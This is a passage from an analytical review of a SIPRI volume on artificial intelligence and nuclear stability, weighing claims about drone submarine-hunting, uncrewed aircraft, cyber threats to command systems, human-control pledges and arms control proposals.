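Entanglement is the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces, so that non-nuclear weapons can threaten nuclear ones. Sauer argues that autonomy makes it worse. Swarms of small drones might search for mobile missile launchers, and Sea Hunter, an uncrewed vessel that the US Navy was then testing, might detect and follow submarines armed with nuclear missiles. A state that expected to lose these forces might feel it had to use them first. The United States had also said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might answer a serious non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, and Russia had long held that position. A conventional strike on a warning radar could therefore bring a nuclear reply even if the attacker had not intended to provoke one.

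Boulanin is more sceptical in chapter 6. Few of the sensors on small uncrewed craft can detect a deeply submerged submarine, and those that can have a short range. Missile submarines patrol such large areas that even a big fleet of searchers would have a negligible chance of finding one. Uncrewed craft might still be useful as a barrier at choke points. Boulanin expected no revolution in nuclear strategy because the software was too unreliable, the sensors and power sources were not good enough to threaten a second-strike capability, and an opponent could respond by jamming communications, deceiving sensors or corrupting training data.

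Horowitz largely agreed in 2026. An underwater drone has to be quiet and last a long time on little power, and it can't easily report what it finds because communication through seawater is difficult. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known choke points, would take an enormous number of sensors. On land, a mobile launcher can drive away after a drone sees it but before a missile arrives, and the attacker would have to catch all the launchers at once. The studies he cites on submarines date from 2016 to 2019, which is a weakness in such a fast-moving field. He also warns that the danger will grow if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume. AI has already done so. In a 2017 survey he cites, the average researcher expected AI to be capable of mathematical research in about 45 years, and it took less than ten. But better software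 alone does not give a drone a larger battery or make it easier to communicate through seawater.

Rickli argues that a threat from AI need not be real to undermine stability, because deterrence depends on what governments believe about each other. He considers misperception of a rival's AI the biggest current challenge to stability. His example is President Putin's boast in 2018 that Russia's underwater drones had hardly any vulnerabilities. The problem is worse with software than it was with missiles, because satellites can't count algorithms.

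A government's false belief that its submarines are exposed could certainly be destabilising, by leading it to build more weapons or adopt launch on warning. The belief is much less likely to cause a war alone, since the government would still have to face a crisis and decide that striking first is better than waiting. It seems more dangerous for an attacker to wrongly think it can find all of a rival's submarines, because it might take risks it would otherwise avoid, and the submarines it missed could still retaliate.

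### Uncrewed aircraft against air defences

Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, writes in chapter 12 about uncrewed combat aircraft built to survive in defended airspace. Their main advantage is numbers, because air forces need many of their crewed aircraft to train pilots and keep them in practice. Britain had about 145 Typhoon fighters, but for this reason only around 55 were generally available for front-line use. Uncrewed aircraft need no such reserve, and air forces can replace them without waiting years for new pilots. They would also have to choose and attack targets without a live communications link, since an advanced enemy would jam it. Bronk considers the technology largely ready. In 2005, American X-45 prototypes found and attacked surface-to-air missile threats as a group, following preset rules.

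China, Russia, North Korea and Pakistan rely heavily on ground-based air defences to protect their most important assets. Bronk argues that if uncrewed aircraft could break through these defences, those governments might fear a disarming first strike and feel pressure to use their nuclear weapons before losing them. He also asks whether governments would shoot down uncrewed aircraft more readily because nobody would die, even if each incident was less provocative.

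It is doubtful that an attacker could disarm a country just by breaking its air defences. The attacker would still have to find the mobile launchers, with the difficulties Horowitz describes. Boulanin also points out that the defender can use the same technology. Machine learning could help air defences recognise targets, and uncrewed aircraft could serve as decoys or flying mines. Bronk himself did not know whether any country would field these aircraft in large numbers.

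### Attacks on supporting computers and on people

Nuclear deterrence needs computers that always let the legitimate leaders detect an attack and respond, and never let anyone else launch. In chapter 13, Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the political scientist S. M. Amadae worry less about the central computers, which militaries guard closely, than about communications satellites, planning simulators and even the networks that carry news to officials. Militaries are more likely to introduce machine learning in these outlying systems, which creates new weaknesses. Machine learning also makes attacks cheaper and harder to trace.

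They admit that it is hard to show how a compromised outlying system could lead to an unauthorised launch. Misjudgement is more plausible. An attacker might disrupt a satellite that it believes serves only conventional forces. If the owner also uses the satellite for nuclear command, it may take the disruption for the start of a nuclear attack. A government that merely begins to doubt its systems could also panic and strike first, while one that does not know its systems have failed could make threats it cannot carry out. Boulanin describes a related temptation to use cyber operations to disable an adversary's missiles before launch. Governments can trust their own deterrents less as such operations improve.

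AI could also be used to deceive people. Boulanin imagines lifelike fake orders that trick a crew into launching a weapon or ignoring an attack. This seems unlikely to work on its own, because US crews check launch orders against codes. Sauer more credibly fears that forged videos could distort what leaders believe about an opponent during a crisis. Avin and Amadae describe an influence campaign that targets officials, officers and possible recruits, and aims to make a country less able or less willing to respond with nuclear weapons. This would lead to war only indirectly, if an enemy came to think that the country would not retaliate.

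### Do weak forces make states automate?

Horowitz's broadest claim is that the less a state trusts its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to automate. If he is right, the routes to nuclear war reinforce each other, because a state that fears for its submarines or launchers will also take risks with its warning system. His evidence in 2019 was thin. He offered only the contrast between Russian and American plans for uncrewed nuclear delivery, and North Korean discussions of using drones to deliver chemical or radiological weapons. In 2026 he named North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as the states most likely to be tempted to automate, but conceded that there was not yet evidence to settle the matter.

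The Soviet Union built Perimetr because it feared for its leaders, not because it lacked warheads, so Perimetr supports the claim only if second-strike capability includes the command system. A state's type of government may also matter as much as the strength of its nuclear force. Horowitz now argues that autocrats distrust their own soldiers and may want a launch to depend on fewer people. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies and both feel insecure, so either could be the cause. China is an autocracy with a much smaller arsenal than Russia or the United States, yet it has said it will keep AI out of the key decisions.

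The claim has also become narrower. In 2019 Horowitz listed early warning among the functions that an insecure state would be more likely to automate, but the United States, whose nuclear force he considered the most advanced in the world, is now exploring AI for that purpose. His 2026 claim is only that confident states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways, which is harder to refute because people can disagree about what is dangerous. States may also have another motive to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. According to Payne's summary, an earlier experiment of theirs suggests that automated threats may be more credible because they leave people with less control. If so, even a state with a secure force would have a reason to automate.

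## What did the contributors propose, and what has been done?

Most of the contributors expected AI to worsen existing dangers rather than create new ones, so many of their remedies are long-standing ones. In chapter 15 Boulanin reviews proposals for safer nuclear postures, more openness between rivals, and new rules, which need not be treaties. Governments have since done most about human control over launch decisions, where a promise requires them to give up little. On nuclear posture and arms control, they have mostly moved away from what was proposed.

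### More time in a crisis

Sauer recommends no-first-use doctrines and a lower alert status for nuclear weapons, arguing that both would give states more time to examine a warning. Under a no-first-use doctrine, a state promises to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. With a lower alert status, crews need hours or days to launch instead of minutes, for example because the state stores its warheads away from its missiles.

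Lower alert would clearly give leaders more time, because they can't launch a nuclear missile within ten minutes of a false alarm if its warhead isn't fitted. A promise of no first use would reduce the danger from false alarms less than Sauer suggests, because leaders who launch on a false warning believe the other side has already fired and wouldn't think they were breaking the promise. It would give them more time only if they also promised to wait for a nuclear explosion before launching. The promise is more relevant to Horowitz's fear that a state losing a conventional war might turn to nuclear weapons.

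Critics of no first use usually object that nobody can verify a promise about intentions. The Soviet Union made such a promise in 1982, but few Western governments believed it, and Russia dropped it in 1993. US allies also worry that a US promise would weaken their protection against a conventional attack. Supporters reply that a state can support its promise with visible steps, such as keeping warheads in storage, and that the promise would at least shape the state's own war plans and training.

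Critics of lowering alert levels warn that if one side starts putting warheads back on missiles in a crisis, the other may think it is preparing to attack and hurry to do the same. Supporters answer that neither side gains much by finishing first as long as both have submarines at sea that can retaliate. A state could instead keep its missiles ready but give up its plans to launch on warning. Its crews would then have nothing alarming to do in a crisis, but its rival could not see the change, so it would be harder to verify than removing warheads.

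States can lower their alert levels without a treaty. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took US bombers and some missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded in kind. But nuclear-armed states have not followed that example since 2019. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states had not abandoned launch on warning and seemed more committed to it. Some have also widened the conditions for nuclear use. A 2022 North Korean law allows pre-emptive use, and Russia's November 2024 doctrine allows a nuclear response to aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear-armed one.

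### What a human in the loop can and cannot prevent

The volume's executive summary suggests a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. In the closing chapter, Boulanin leaves this idea out and says that talks may not need to produce a new treaty.

Such an agreement would rule out a machine that launches by itself, but a machine's error could still lead a person to launch. Suppose a warning program detects every real attack but raises one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real surprise attack is one in a thousand each year. Over a thousand years there would be about a hundred false alarms and one real attack, so any given alarm would be about 99 per cent likely to be false. Yet an officer who had watched the program work correctly every day for nine years would be inclined to believe it. The officer helps only if he or she has information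 from another source, as Petrov did.

The scope of a pledge therefore matters, and the pledges differ. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" could extend the promise to early warning and intelligence. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This pledge was politically more important because it included China, but its wording is narrower. A state could honour it even if software produced all the information its leaders had about an attack.

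Su and colleagues conclude that states broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions must stay in human hands. They find no clear official position from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. The commander of Russia's land-based missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because Russia had not yet fully studied the technology. His objection is weaker than a refusal on principle, since it would disappear if the technology improved.

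Since 2014, states have argued in UN talks about how to describe human control over lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to keep significant control over both selection and attack. Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement. The United States prefers the term "human judgement" and sets a stricter standard for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. Its 2022 nuclear policy review promised a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use.

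Some non-nuclear states object to the principle of human control itself. The United States wanted a sentence on nuclear decisions in the political declaration on military AI that it promoted in 2023, but dropped it when seeking other countries' support. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear states feared that stressing human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Their worry is understandable, but a state can oppose all use of nuclear weapons and still prefer that a machine not order it.

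Attempts to make the promise binding have had little success. A 2023 bill in the US Congress would have barred spending on the launch of a nuclear weapon by an autonomous system, but Congress only declared a policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution is not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

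The use of AI before a launch decision is growing. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI had become integral to the command's mission because it helps interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball quotes this statement in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and argues that faster operations may weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the final decision. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) want states to go beyond "human in the loop" and set guidelines on how far and in what ways they may use AI in nuclear systems. That seems right, because existing pledges mostly forbid things that hardly any government says it wants to do.

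### Openness and restraint between rivals

Several contributors want nuclear powers to tell each other more about their automation and AI. Borrie recommends regular meetings between their armed forces, so that each understands how the others use automation in early warning and command. Soviet and US officers met often during the cold war, though not always productively. Rickli asks nuclear powers to give "the highest priority" to communicating clearly and accurately about their AI capabilities, because false beliefs about those capabilities could drive an arms race.

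Rickli's proposal is weakened by governments' incentive to overstate their AI capabilities. A government that admits its AI is poor may invite pressure from a rival, while one that exaggerates may hope to deter attack. Statements alone will therefore not reassure rivals, and software is much harder to verify than missiles. Satellites can photograph a silo, and inspectors can count warheads, but a drone that waits for a human order may look the same as one that does not, and its owner could change it with an update after the inspectors leave. Letting inspectors read the code would also show them where to attack it, and with machine learning they would mostly find millions of numbers instead of readable rules. They could take a digital fingerprint of an approved program and check later that the file was the same, but they would still have to establish that it was the program in use.

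Anja Kaspersen and Chris King, the UN disarmament officials who wrote chapter 14, suggest that states first make politically binding commitments, such as explaining how they are bringing new technology into their military doctrines. States would also agree not to interfere with one another's command and control, and not to test or deploy destabilizing new capabilities. Kaspersen and King favour codes of conduct and other "soft law" because technology may change before governments can negotiate and ratify a treaty.

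Avin and Amadae want a similar norm against cyber operations that target nuclear systems or the people who run them. They reject the 2018 US policy review's suggestion of deterring such operations with nuclear threats. A victim may not know who attacked it, or whether anyone did, so the threat would add another way for a mistake to start a war. They also argue that rivals should share good security practices, since the United States could lose more than anyone if Russia's nuclear command system malfunctioned.

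The common-interest argument for a promise not to intrude into nuclear command networks is persuasive, but few intelligence services would willingly give up that access. An intruder who only wants to read messages may also look the same as one preparing to disable the network. States disagree about whether satellites and radars that serve both nuclear and conventional forces count as nuclear systems. A promise might still help by making officials think harder before they approve an intrusion.

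The war in Ukraine exposed another gap, because an agreement between nuclear powers would not have bound Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, Ukrainian drones with AI guidance damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It is also hard to see why a country under invasion would agree not to attack the invader's bombers.

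SIPRI's own follow-up was cautious. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, the project's final report, recommended four kinds of measure:

- Make officials, companies and the public more aware of the risks.
- Increase transparency and confidence between nuclear-armed states.
- Work together on solving the problems and on using AI for arms control.
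- Agree on concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces.

The contributors found it hard to imagine AI alone causing the use of nuclear weapons, and gave at least as much weight to political tension and poor communication. They also warned that conditions for arms control talks had worsened dramatically.

Those conditions have worsened further. New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026. The Arms Control Association warns that both countries could now enlarge their arsenals for the first time in decades. The treaty's inspections and notifications, which Russia had already suspended in 2023, have also ended. The two countries no longer have a working agreement even on weapons that inspectors can count, so an agreement on software is unlikely any time soon.

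Researchers have kept making proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study sponsored by the US State Department, proposed confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear command. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, wants a halt to high-risk AI in nuclear systems until states agree on a framework for judging the risks. Su and colleagues suggest hotlines for incidents involving AI, a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, and rules of behaviour modelled on the 1972 Soviet–US agreement on incidents at sea. Such rules look more practical than limits on code, because the other side can see a dangerous manoeuvre without knowing what software caused it.

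Kaspersen and King had hoped that states would take up technological risks at the 2020 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The pandemic delayed the conference until 2022, and Russia blocked its final document. In 2019, they found that discussions of technological risk in the treaty's meetings covered only cyber vulnerabilities. But in papers for the 2026 conference, groups of non-nuclear states warned that AI could cause errors and faster escalation, and that biased data or design flaws could lead to misinterpretation. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea says it has left, so its meetings cannot settle the matter among all nuclear-armed states.

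None of this shows that the SIPRI volume changed any government's policy. Later SIPRI papers cite its chapters, which is evidence that it influenced researchers at the same institute.

### Protecting the computers

States can take some precautions without an agreement. Avin and Amadae set out measures against cyber threats in a long table, which covers everything from launch procedures to public opinion. This is a selection:

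| What to protect | In peacetime | When someone probes for weaknesses | During an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision procedures | Strict protocols; more time to decide; no autonomy or machine learning | Routine tests and simulations | Isolate the problem, find its source, evaluate it |
| Nuclear command and control | Backups; separation from other systems; no autonomy, machine learning or outside contracts | Monitoring and testing | Switch to backups and buy time |
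| Conventional surveillance | Risk assessment; nuclear-level protection if it also serves nuclear forces | Monitoring, possibly with machine learning | Isolate it and use backups |
| Nuclear and military staff | Vetting, training and good careers | Routine checks and practice attacks | Expose and restrict the attacker |

Most of this is sound practice however AI develops. The ban on machine learning is more contentious. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, argues that AI could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, but that its limitations could also raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". A total ban might also leave defenders slower than attackers who use machine learning to find flaws. But a state could allow machine learning for detecting network intruders and forbid it for judging whether missiles are coming, because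 the two uses can be kept separate.

The United States has not adopted the ban. In 2024, the head of its Strategic Command praised AI for its potential to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. Such integration would increase the number of systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces, which Avin and Amadae want states to protect as strictly as nuclear ones. The advice against outside contracts has also become harder to follow, because private companies build the most capable models. OpenAI and Microsoft work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, partly on securing nuclear materials and weapons. Anthropic has worked with the US nuclear security agency on software that detects potentially harmful conversations about nuclear technology. Both projects fit Kaspersen and King's call to involve industry, but neither limits what armed forces may do with AI.

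### Norms for uncrewed aircraft and tools for inspectors

Bronk wants the European members of NATO to help shape the norms for uncrewed combat aircraft. He thinks they will have little influence if they only try to restrict weapons they neither possess nor understand, so he thinks they should take part in experiments with these aircraft. Boulanin agrees that allies could start the discussion but adds that it must also include Russia, China and India. Bronk is probably right about influence, but the competition he wants norms to restrain would increase if more countries built these aircraft.

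The UN talks on autonomous weapons are the main place where such norms might emerge. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November they committed to developing regulations by 2028, as Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the agreement and left open whether the rules will be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

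Kaspersen and King also see AI as a tool for arms control. Software that recognises objects in satellite images could let more countries, and even private groups, check whether a state is keeping its commitments. A team led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used machine learning to pick out possible nuclear tests in seismic recordings. In 2018 a University of Tokyo team predicted the direction in which radioactive material would spread up to 33 hours ahead, with an average success rate of 85 per cent. Seismology suits machine learning far better than missile warning does, because instruments have recorded vast numbers of earthquakes and many nuclear tests. Errors are also less dangerous, since analysts have time to check a suspicious tremor.

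Their other suggestion is the distributed ledger, a record that many parties hold so that nobody can secretly alter an entry. Governments could use one to track export licences and the final buyers of sensitive equipment. This would make it harder to forge a licence or divert a shipment later, but it would not reveal a buyer who lied in the first entry, so inspectors would still have to visit factories.
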